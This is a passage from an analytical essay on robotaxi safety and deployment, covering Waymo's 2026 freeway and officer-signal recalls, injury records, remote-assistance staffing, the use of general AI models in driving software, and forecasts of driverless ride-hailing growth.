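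| November 11 | California bars the cars from its freeways |
| By November 18 | Waymo stops driverless freeway trips throughout the United States |
| November 19 | Waymo files a second freeway recall, for 4,488 vehicles |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes for the spring incursions. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The June update was meant to correct both. It also made the cars slow down whenever they detected that they might be in a construction zone, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo changed its operations as well, so that it could identify planned closures in advance and give the cars more remote help. (The report dates the return to freeways to June 25, slightly earlier than the July date that Engadget gave.)

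The June correction was a serious attempt at a fix, but it worked only temporarily, if at all. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites 11 autumn incidents from the new recall documents. If there were none between June 25 and October 1, the correction worked for about 14 weeks, whereas the measures Waymo took after the Phoenix incidents failed in less than four. The difference might be progress, or it might reflect how much the cars drove on freeways in each period, which Waymo hasn't published.

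The autumn incidents have two possible explanations. If "freeway construction zone" is a single kind of situation, the one-encounter assumption has failed, because the fleet met that kind at least 13 times in the spring and still mishandled it in the autumn. Alternatively, each layout is its own kind, and the June update fixed only the layouts Waymo knew about. In that case the corrections work, but the tail of rare situations is heavy even within one familiar category. Waymo hasn't published enough detail to show which explanation is right. The November recall still has no permanent remedy.

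California's Department of Motor Vehicles also cited an incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco in which a Waymo tried to get past a traffic break, with no lanes closed by cones. In a traffic break, a highway patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic while crews clear debris from the road ahead. Rivers reports that the Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

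In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes meeting his first traffic break soon after moving to California. He had never heard of the practice and was confused, but he saw a police car swerving in front of him with its lights on, so he slowed down and stayed behind it. His experience illustrates well what supporters of general intelligence have in mind, since he needed no earlier encounters and could rely on already knowing what police are for. Hogan still expects engineers to solve the cases that robotaxis fail to handle as they come up, "recall by recall", much as people learn them.

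### An officer the car could no longer see

Waymo filed another recall on November 19, over intersections where people direct traffic by hand. The fullest public account, from the car-enthusiast site AutoSpies (2026), broadly matches the agency report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

On May 8, 2026, a Waymo reached an intersection where officers were directing traffic. It stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross-traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. It is unclear from either account whether anyone was hurt.

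The car had recognised the officer, interpreted the signal correctly and followed it, but it wrongly treated the instruction as ending once the officer was out of sight. A human driver knows that the officer is still there behind the passing truck and still wants the car to wait.

Engineers can fix this without giving the software any understanding of police officers. They could have the car remember the last signal and stay stopped until someone waves it on or it has other good evidence that the instruction has ended. Tracking things that have gone out of sight is a familiar problem in robotics. But this rule could leave the car waiting after the officer gets into a patrol car and leaves. Hogan lists other complications, such as a person who isn't a police officer waving the car through a red light. Each of these has a plausible fix too. The dispute is over whether the unsolved situations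 will ever become rare enough for these systems to match human drivers' injury record.

The formula assumes that a fix arrives immediately, so it makes any fleet that takes months to correct a fault look safer than it is. Waymo started sending out this correction in mid-September and finished on November 6, about six months after the crash. At the fleet's pace in early 2026, the cars would have driven about 90 million miles in that time, some of those miles with the fault still in place. If this kind of situation led to a collision once every 50 million miles, the delay would have allowed one or two more collisions.

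### Few injuries so far, or an early warning

The injury case that looks worst for Waymo began with a routing error, not construction. On a rainy morning in October 2025, before the company had opened freeway driving to its whole fleet, the error sent a car that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it safely, but then an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain and declined to go to hospital, according to Understanding AI.

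| Problem | Known events | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates, 2022–2024 | At least 7 low-speed crashes | None |
| School buses, 2025–2026 | At least 27 passes in Austin and Atlanta | None |
| Stopped on US 101, October 2025 | 1 crash between two other vehicles | 2 people with back pain |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | 1 car in San Antonio | None |
| Officer's signal, May 2026 | 1 collision | Not stated |
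| Closed freeway lanes, April–November 2026 | 24 incidents | None |

One reading of this record is that the cars fail to understand some situations, but that these failures seldom hurt anyone. That may be because a car that has misunderstood a scene can usually still see the people and objects in it. Waymo says in its school-bus filing that its collision-avoidance sensors and software kept working while its cars were passing the buses. Hogan similarly doubts that the outcome of the traffic break would have been very bad.

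The January 2026 crash near a Santa Monica school also fits this reading. According to Land Line, a child got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between two vehicles, and a Waymo travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. This is a common hazard that driving instructors warn every learner about.

The failures can also be read as warnings of injuries that haven't happened yet. Even if all 24 freeway incidents were independent, the absence of injuries would be compatible with a chance of injury as high as about 12 percent per incident. Several cars made the same mistake on the same night, so the incidents weren't independent and the true limit is higher. Active construction zones contain workers on foot, and a car that hits a worker at freeway speed will probably kill them. In the school-bus incident, a student was still in the road and could have been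 hit.

We can't tell which of these readings is right from the fleet's overall injury record, because it would look much the same under either. If a tenth of the 24 freeway incidents had injured somebody, that would be two or three injury crashes in a year in which the fleet, at its usual rate and its early-2026 pace, would have about 120. The published percentage would barely change. If those two or three crashes had caused serious injuries or deaths, they would have more than doubled the fleet's serious crashes, from about two a year to more than four. That would still be far fewer than the roughly 39 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

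That calculation supports the narrow view, given its assumptions. Even on a pessimistic guess, the known failures of understanding would not have kept Waymo from parity with human drivers across all its driving. They might have done so on freeways, where it drives fewer miles and human drivers crash less often per mile. To use invented figures, if the cars drove 10 million freeway miles that year, they entered a closed lane or ramp about once every 420,000 miles, and if they drove 50 million, about once every 2 million. Nobody has published how often human drivers do this.

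The injury count can also miss this type of failure, because Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. The crash on US 101 would be excluded if, as the account suggests, the SUV and the pickup hit only each other and the railing. One such crash hardly affects the total, but Understanding AI found that when Waymo's cars make mistakes, they nearly always err on the side of caution, often by stopping in the wrong place. A car that does this is more likely than most to cause a crash in which nothing touches it.

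For city streets, the evidence better supports the view that these failures cause few injuries. The cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles there, so unusual situations that often hurt people would have shown up by now. The warning deserves more weight for freeways, where the cars had driven for only about a year, with long interruptions, and repeated the same general mistake after a fleet-wide correction. California's regulator has in effect taken that position. CBS News reports that the ban will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. A low injury rate won't be enough to meet that condition.

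## How much the systems rely on remote staff and general AI models

When Waymo corrected its freeway software in June 2026, it also arranged for remote staff to give the cars more help. The more the cars depend on such help, or on AI models trained on much more than driving, the weaker their injury record is as evidence about narrow software.

### How a car gets help from a person

Remote assistance leaves the driving to the software, whereas in remote driving a person steers and brakes the car over a video link. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes remote assistance at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. Its staff can't steer, brake or accelerate a truck, but they can send it guidance about an unusual road closure, much as a dispatcher advises a human driver.

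Waymo's software sends a request for help when it meets an ambiguous scene, sometimes one it could handle alone. The request goes to an available worker whom Waymo has certified for that kind of question. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the worker sees a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected and live video from its exterior cameras, which they can rewind. In most exchanges the worker only answers a question, for example by confirming which lane is closed when cones stand in an odd pattern. In harder cases the worker can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it to consider.

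The software keeps control while it waits for remote staff to respond, and usually resolves the problem before they do. It checks any advice against current sensor data. Waymo's letter to Congress gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. If a car remains stuck, Waymo can send someone to drive it away.

Remote staff are too slow to prevent collisions, so the software has to make the split-second decisions about braking and swerving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for the company's American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels 3 to 6 metres in the time a signal takes to go there and back, and more than 50 metres if the worker takes five seconds to study the scene and reply.

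In the January 2026 crash near the Santa Monica school, the car braked by itself before hitting the child. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a remote worker in Michigan then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

Waymo's staff don't drive its cars remotely, so moving one quickly may require someone at the scene. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who needed about 30 seconds to get into a Waymo. While in contact with the company, he then took nearly a minute to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a parking garage.

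### What the companies disclosed in 2026

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. All seven refused to disclose how often staff help their vehicles, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. They were more open about what staff may do, and most gave some figure for the delay.

| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay in milliseconds |
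|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 in the US, 250 abroad |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 |
| Motional | Review path plans | 300 to staff, 80 back |
| Zoox | Give guidance | At worst 333 |
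| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not given |

Tesla comes closest to remote driving. Its staff can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, reboot its systems or change its destination. According to Tesla's letter, they can also take direct control of a stopped car once everything else has failed. This lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

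Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour, a car moves only about 1.3 metres in that time, which removes much of the danger. But in its letter, Tesla doesn't answer the questions about delay, how often staff intervene, or crashes they contributed to. We therefore can't tell from its robotaxis' short record how well the software would do without remote staff.

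Waymo also has a tool that comes close to remote driving. With it, a specially trained worker can prompt a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo said in February 2026 that nobody had ever used it outside training. The company had the testing firm TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance in 2025, including whether the work counted as assistance or remote driving. Waymo says the audit confirmed it was following the industry's guidelines, which supports its claim that staff don't drive the cars but doesn't show how often the cars need their help.

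### A wrong answer about a school bus

The clearest error traced to remote advice is the Austin school-bus incident of January 12, 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

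Markey's office asked whether the worker had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had shown the worker an outdated picture. The investigation is unfinished, but neither explanation looks likely. The worker was in Michigan, not in the Philippines, where Waymo's staff hold local licences. The delay to Waymo's American centres is a fraction of a second, and the bus was signalling throughout.

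Every company told the senator that its software would ignore dangerous advice. This is believable when the sensors can measure the danger, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. It is less believable when the advice concerns what a scene means, because the software sends such questions when it cannot interpret the scene confidently. The Waymo either had no independent evidence that the answer was wrong or gave that evidence too little weight.

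The incident also shows that remote staff don't always improve a fleet's record, because the software had done the right thing and a person undid it. Nobody outside the companies knows how common such errors are compared with the ones staff prevent. Motional said in its letter that remote assistance has never contributed to a crash or near miss involving its vehicles, while Waymo treated this information as confidential.

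### How much work 70 people could do

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half were in Arizona and Michigan, and half were in the Philippines. Waymo's specialists who handle collisions and deal with the police all work in the United States. According to Rivers' figures, the fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by November, so the ratio may have changed.

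The ratio limits how much help the cars could have been getting. They drove about 4 million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 miles an hour. If their average speed was 15 miles per hour (a guess), about 1,600 cars were driving at a typical moment, or about 23 for each worker. Even if the workers had never paused, they could have attended to at most 4.4 percent of the cars at once. The real share must be lower, because workers wait for requests and do other jobs, such as checking whether a car is clean.

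Given Waymo's staffing, its cars could need about as much help as Cruise's did, or far less. In 2023, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that staff were assisting its cars 2 to 4 percent of the time. The company added that a session typically occurred every four to five miles, Gizmodo reported. Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*.

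A count of requests would also be misleading on its own. Vogt said that many of Cruise's requests were resolved before a person looked at them, according to Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023). Waymo says the same of "a vast majority" of its own requests, and that the number per mile has fallen materially. Vogt replied "Why?" when asked whether Cruise could ever remove remote oversight, according to Popular Science's *CEO of self-driving car company admits that humans may always be part*. A company may reasonably keep a cheap precaution long after its cars could manage without it.

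Still, a small share of driving time could include most of the difficult moments. People who think driving needs common sense cite odd cones, blocked streets and unclear signals, which are the situations the software refers to remote staff. If staff supply the right answer in those situations, then m, the fleet's injury rate in unusual situations relative to human drivers, partly measures human judgement. Waymo could usefully disclose how many times an answer changed what the car did, and what the software would otherwise have done. It logs every interaction, so it could probably work this out.

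### If every request ended in a stop

If there were no remote staff and cars stopped whenever the software couldn't resolve a situation, the extra stops would cause some crashes. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 0.67 vehicles per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77, so the stops would have to add 3.1 per million miles to reach the human rate.

| Miles between unresolved requests | Stops per million miles | Injury risk per stop that would erase the lead |
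|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200,000 | 1 in 65,000 |
| 50 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,500 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 1 in 650 |

Ordinary stops are much safer than any of these. Waymo's cars were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes over 271.3 million miles. If they stopped in traffic once a mile, which is another guess, they had at most one such crash per 3 million stops. An unexpected stop would have to be nearly 50 times as dangerous as an ordinary one to erase the lead if there were one unresolved request every five miles, and nearly 500 times as dangerous if there were one every 50 miles.

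A stop that other drivers don't expect could well be dozens of times as dangerous as a routine one, partly because it can last much longer. A car that waits 20 minutes for a recovery crew stands in the road 40 times as long as one at a 30-second red light. If unresolved requests came every five miles, the fleet might lose its lead over human drivers. But the software resolves most requests itself, so unresolved ones are probably much rarer, and the fleet would probably keep its lead on city streets without remote staff. The estimate doesn't support the same conclusion for freeways, where stopping in a lane is much more dangerous.

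Without remote staff, the taxi service would suffer more than the injury record. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but at some signals it sent staff a request for confirmation. Cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the surge of requests created a backlog, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service in the area.

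Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is hard when the system treats each car separately. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) warns that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could obstruct the emergency response to an earthquake or fire.

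Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions with dark traffic signals more decisively. It said the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment, when it was being especially cautious. This moved at least one kind of decision from people to software. If Waymo published the number of confirmation requests and crashes at dark signals before and after the change, outsiders could see whether the human checks had improved safety.

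### From separate modules to large learned models

A traditional driving system is a chain of modules. One detects objects, another predicts where they will go, a third plans a path and a fourth turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers decide what information each module passes to the next, typically a list of objects with their sizes, positions and speeds. They can test each module separately, but if the list has no entry for a pedestrian's skateboard or an officer's gesture, no later module can use that information.

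Developers have replaced more and more of this chain with neural networks, which pass on long lists of numbers whose meaning they learn in training. Tesla adopted an end-to-end system for city driving in version 12 of its supervised software in 2024, and said a single network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. An end-to-end design doesn't by itself make a system general, because a network trained only on driving video, however large, is trained as narrowly as the modules it replaced.

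A vision-language model is a clearer departure because developers first train it on enormous numbers of images and texts from outside driving, so that it can describe pictures or answer questions about them. It may therefore associate a burning car with danger, or read a handwritten "road closed" sign, even if neither appears in a fleet's logs. Developers then train it on driving until it can produce a path for the car.

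In *EMMA* (2024), Hwang, Xu and colleagues at Waymo built a driving model from Gemini, Google's general AI model. It received camera images, plus the car's recent movements and its route as text, and wrote out the planned path as a series of coordinates. It could also detect objects and trace the layout of the road. EMMA was a research project with serious limits. It could process only a few images at a time, didn't use lidar or radar, and needed a great deal of computation.

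Waymo described a more practical design in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). A fast component combines camera, lidar and radar data to react quickly. A slower one, a vision-language model trained with Gemini and then on Waymo's driving data, interprets rare and complicated scenes. In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle ahead, the fast component may find enough space to pass, while the slower one can indicate that the car should take another route. Another network uses the output of both to predict other people's movements and propose paths, and a separate layer checks those paths before the car follows them.

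The largest versions of these models are too slow to run in a car. Waymo trains smaller networks to reproduce what the large ones do, a process called distillation. Nvidia, which sells computers and software to carmakers, recommends that developers distil Alpamayo, its family of openly available driving models, into their own systems. Alpamayo writes out a short chain of reasoning about the scene along with its planned path.

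General knowledge can also reach a driving system through the simulations it practices in. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes and was trained on a very wide range of video. The simulator produces both camera and lidar data, and it can create scenes that the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. This partly answers Musk's objection that a simulation is always simpler than reality, because the simulator no longer draws only on driving data. But a simulated tornado can look plausible and still be inaccurate, and Waymo has few real encounters to check it against.

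### Tests without the general component

Published tests give some idea of what a general AI model adds, though none measures injuries. Hwang, Xu and colleagues compared a version of their driving model that started from Gemini with one that started from random values and so had none of Gemini's knowledge. The Gemini version predicted the recorded driver's path somewhat more accurately. In a separate test, having the model write out its reasoning before giving a path improved its planning by up to 6.7 percent. Most of the gain came from naming the important objects and stating a general decision, such as slowing down. Describing the scene made hardly any difference.

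The first comparison is more relevant to the dispute, but it used a poor test. The models had to match recorded drives in a public collection called nuScenes, and their choices didn't affect what happened next. Li, Yu and colleagues showed in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) that a simple network could score about as well on this collection without camera images, using only the car's own speed and recent movement. A small improvement on such a test is very weak evidence of how a car would handle a burning vehicle.

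Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) compared a driving model that writes out its reasoning with a version that only produces a path, focusing on difficult scenes. The reasoning model's planned paths were up to 12 percent more accurate in challenging cases, and it had fewer near-collisions in simulation. Both versions had general training, so the comparison measures the value of step-by-step reasoning but not that of broad knowledge.

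Waymo's history provides a rougher test based on real crashes. Its early safety study covered 7.1 million miles driven through October 2023, before Google launched the first version of Gemini that December. The cars' lead over human drivers in injury crashes was already nearly as large as it is today, so Gemini is very unlikely to have produced it. The sample was small and came from fewer cities, and remote staff were already helping the cars. Even so, this is good evidence that a driving system can match human drivers' injury record on some city streets without a general model.

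### Whether such systems still count as narrow

A system distilled from a broad model can still be narrow in what it does. If the network in the car can interpret a road scene but can't write a letter or learn bookkeeping, it fits the definition of a narrow driving system, just as a pocket calculator is narrow even though designing one took broad intelligence. Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence supports this. But nobody outside Waymo knows how many of Gemini's other abilities remain in the networks that run in Waymo's cars.

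The opposing view is that companies wouldn't have turned to general models if training on driving had been enough. Waymo gives this view some support by saying that it uses Gemini's knowledge for rare and unfamiliar scenes, where Marcus and Mitchell expected narrow software to fail. But an operator that had already matched human drivers' injury record would still want to make fewer requests to staff and open in new cities more quickly, and a general model may help with either.

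The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since one describes what the finished software can do and the other describes what it took to train it. The early record on city streets suggests that narrow training was enough to match human drivers' injury record. The turn to general models is modest evidence for the weaker claim that driving in many more places takes common sense. It gives little support to the claim that driving is AGI-complete, because a vision-language model can recognise a burning car without being able to do everything a person can. General training has also not guaranteed common sense so far. Waymo's cars were still entering closed freeway lanes in 2026, after the company had described the Gemini-trained component.

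Waymo could settle much of this by replaying its most unusual recorded encounters in simulation with the slower component switched off, and reporting how often the car would have hit something or ignored a closure. A harder but better test would train two networks of the same size on the same driving data, one starting from Gemini and the other from scratch. The general model would be useful but not necessary if the network trained from scratch did as well in construction zones and around police officers. But if that network kept failing there however much driving data it received, supporters of the narrow view would have to concede that some of the knowledge a driver needs comes from outside driving.

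Remote staff complicate even that test, because the software can be trained on their answers. Motional says that path plans reviewed by its staff can become training data, which reduces the need for help later. After enough corrections, a car might handle a blocked street alone because its software had been trained on what people did in hundreds of similar cases. Part of a narrow system's record could therefore come from human judgement, so a fair test would need scenes that neither the staff nor the training data had covered.

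## What each view implies for forecasts of deployment

If narrow systems can match human drivers' injury record, forecasters can predict the spread of driverless cars mostly from miles driven, cities served, costs and permits. If matching that record requires human-level general intelligence, growth in a few cities is a poor guide to later growth, because wide deployment can't happen until AGI is developed.

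In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 2047. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Someone who accepts those dates and thinks that driving everywhere requires AGI shouldn't expect a car that can do it much before the middle of the century.

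### A mixed forecast for two targets

A forecaster who isn't sure which view is right can combine them. Let p be the probability that narrow systems are enough for a particular target. Let n be the chance that companies reach the target by a given date if narrow systems are enough, and g the chance that they reach it by then if they need AGI first. Then

chance of reaching the target = pn + (1 − p)g

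The value of g should be lower than the chance of AGI by that date, because companies would still have to build the cars, test them and get permits.

The table applies the formula to two targets for the end of 2035. The first is driverless taxi service in at least 50 of the 100 largest American cities. The second is a car on sale or for hire that can drive anywhere a person can. All the numbers are illustrative.

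| | 50 large US cities | Anywhere a person can drive |
|---|---|---|
| p, narrow systems are enough | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| n, target reached if they are | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| g, target reached if AGI must come first | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Forecast | 77% | 21% |
| Forecast if g rises to 0.60 | 79% | 48% |

Someone who expects AGI very soon might raise g from 0.15 to 0.60. That hardly changes the forecast for cities but more than doubles the forecast for driving anywhere. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive can therefore still make similar forecasts for robotaxis in a city like Denver.

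The formula leaves out systems that are broader than narrow software but fall short of AGI. If half of the 0.60 left for AGI in the second column went to such systems, and they had a 35 percent chance of success by 2035, the forecast would rise from 21 to 27 percent.

### How large the fleets are now

Waymo's total grew from 22 million rider-only miles in June 2024 to 271.3 million in June 2026, about a twelvefold increase. Another twelvefold increase would bring it above 3 billion by June 2028. But El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the current pace at about 50 million miles a quarter, which would bring the total to only about 670 million by then. A forecast based on miles therefore depends heavily on which growth rate it assumes.

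Ride counts don't show which view is right. According to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and reported more than 500,000 early in 2026. The company was still using the 500,000 figure in October, so growth may have slowed, or Waymo may not have published a new number. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that California's regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week. That was a record after a slow summer. At that rate, California may account for as much as 70 percent of Waymo's rides, which gives one state's regulators a great deal of influence over the total.

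The number of places has grown faster. Waymo served five metropolitan areas at the end of 2025. It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, and by October it was in 15. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relays Bloomberg's estimates of how many cars it had in each area at the start of September:

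| Metropolitan area | Waymo cars | Service area in square miles |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | over 1,200 | over 330 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 340 |
| Austin | over 300 | over 150 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 100 |
| Miami | over 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Houston | over 50 | 50 |

About 70 percent of the fleet was in the first three areas, so a count of cities makes the service look more evenly spread than it is. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five areas, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that even before the November ban, passengers could use freeways in only five of the 15 areas. Long trips take much longer without freeways, which makes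 a larger service area less useful.

Tesla started much later and is growing quickly from a small base. It had logged only 380,000 driverless miles by late July 2026 (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*), but reached 3.1 million by October 18. By mid-November it offered 24-hour service in eight cities, while its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still ran under supervision, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala (2026).

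Texas's register of automated vehicles listed 1,507 Tesla vehicles and 1,321 Waymo vehicles on November 17, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). But not every registered car is necessarily carrying passengers. Bloomberg's estimates suggest that Waymo had only about 500 cars serving Texas in September, so a forecaster who counted registrations could overstate the active fleet more than twofold.

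Tesla has also begun to invite some customers to buy the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that Tesla aims to deliver the first ones in December 2026. Private sales could spread driverless cars faster than a taxi fleet, since the buyers supply the capital. But the first buyers will live in the Texas cities where Tesla already runs its service, so the sales don't yet show that the cars can drive everywhere.

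China also has robotaxis in large numbers in some cities, according to the World Economic Forum (2025).

### How past forecasts turned out

Elon Musk's promises are the best-known failed forecasts. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks quotes a 2019 article that lists several. At about the same time, Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and then co-founded Aurora, gave more cautious dates. Brooks published his own dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has scored them every year since. The table shows how some of these forecasts stood in late 2026.

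| Forecast | Date set | Result | Difficulty assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2015: Teslas with "complete autonomy" | 2017 | Missed | Too little |
| Musk, 2017: people can sleep in a moving Tesla | About 2019 | Missed | Too little |
| Musk, 2019: a million cars that nobody needs to watch | 2020 | Missed | Too little |
| Urmson, 2019: tens of thousands of driverless vehicles | About 2024 | Missed | Too little |
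| Brooks, 2018: taxis with free choice of pick-up point in one city | Not before 2032 | Waymo offered this by 2025, with remote help | Too much |
| Brooks, 2018: taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | Not before 2028 | Open, probably right | About right |
| Brooks, 2018: a major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | By 2031 | Open, looks unlikely | Too little |

Other executives made forecasts like Musk's. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 forecasts about self-driving that executives had made by 2017. By Brooks's count, none of the 18 that had fallen due by the end of 2025 had come true. Forecasters outside the industry were more cautious. Early in 2016, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of fully autonomous cars by 2018 at 35 percent, in response to the question *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (zavaindar, 2015).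 The cars didn't arrive by then, but one miss can't show that 35 percent was too high.

The errors in Musk's forecasts have become smaller. In 2025 he named six more places that Tesla's robotaxis would reach by the end of that year, and they reached none of them by then. By November 2026 they were running without supervision in three of the six, Dallas, Houston and Miami. Even in Austin, where the service began, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported in August only that the fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously. Musk's first target date, which was for autonomous driving everywhere, was nine years earlier.

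Brooks has a much better record, but most of his predictions have the form "no earlier than". Such a prediction fails only if something happens early, so a late date is safe unless progress is fast. This makes his clearest miss more significant. He admits that San Francisco had a service that "looks and feels like" the one he expected no earlier than 2032, eight years before that date. He doesn't count this as a failure because remote staff help the cars. That is a fair point about what companies promised in 2018, but his date would have badly misled anyone using it to plan a taxi business.

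He also underestimated how well the cars would cope with ordinary streets. In 2019 he replied to a reader that autonomy would come within Urmson's time frame "but only in modified geographies". Waymo now drives on unmodified streets in 15 metropolitan areas. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was years away from any realistic deployment of a car without a steering wheel, but the company opened public Cybercab rides in Austin that September.

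In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in the summer of 2026, Brooks declared his 50-city prediction correct 18 months early, after agreeing to count services with remote help. He argued that Waymo would go from five cities to ten during 2026 and could not then quintuple in 2027. Waymo reached 15 metropolitan areas. If it tripled again at the same rate, it would reach 50 around November 2027, just soon enough to prove him wrong. If the number doubled each year, it would reach 50 in mid-2028, and if Waymo added ten a year, in the spring of 2030. Brooks is still likely to be right, because tripling from 15 is harder than tripling from five, but by a smaller margin than he thought. The count also depends on what qualifies as a city, since Waymo's Bay Area service includes both San Francisco and San Jose.

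In 2022 the programmer John Carmack bet Jeff Atwood, co-founder of the website Stack Overflow, $10,000 for charity that Level 5 cars would be commercially available to passengers in major cities by January 1, 2030. Robotaxis are already spreading in major cities and will very probably be in many of them by then. But a Level 5 car has to drive anywhere a person could, and as of January 2026 Brooks knew of no company that claimed to have one, so Atwood is ahead.

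Optimists' worst forecasts were for cars that could drive anywhere, while Brooks was most clearly too pessimistic about taxis in particular cities. Both sides seem to have treated forecasting these two kinds of deployment as a single problem.

### What forecasters expect now

The most useful current forecasts are for the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected 20 percent by 2030. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the panel's starting point, 0.27 percent in the last quarter of 2024, and the forecasts of Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel.

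| | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 7.3% | 20% |
| Dan Mayland | 2.2% | 17.3% |

Mayland doubled the share each year, which takes it from 0.27 percent to about 2.2 percent after three years and 17.3 percent after six. In the median expert's forecast, the share triples each year until 2027 and then grows by only about 40 percent a year.

Waymo's ride counts provide a rough check on these forecasts. The company was giving about 150,000 rides a week in late 2024, so its current 500,000 a week would be about 0.9 percent of American trips if the national total hasn't changed. Mayland's method implies about 1.1 percent by the end of 2026. To reach the experts' figure of 7.3 percent in 2027, driverless services would need to carry about eight times as many passengers as Waymo does now, so that figure looks much too high. Their figure for 2030 could still be right, since ridership would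 have to slightly more than double each year to reach it.

A share of 20 percent would be about 11 million rides a week. Waymo's 4,488 cars average at least 110 rides a week each, so operators would need up to 100,000 cars at that rate. On the narrow view, whether 2030 is realistic depends largely on whether operators can build, finance and maintain a fleet more than 20 times the size of Waymo's.

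Mayland thought his forecast would be too low if regulators were relaxed and Musk could turn existing Teslas into driverless taxis almost at once, and too high if an accident led to a backlash. One year without growth would halve his 2030 forecast to about 8.6 percent.

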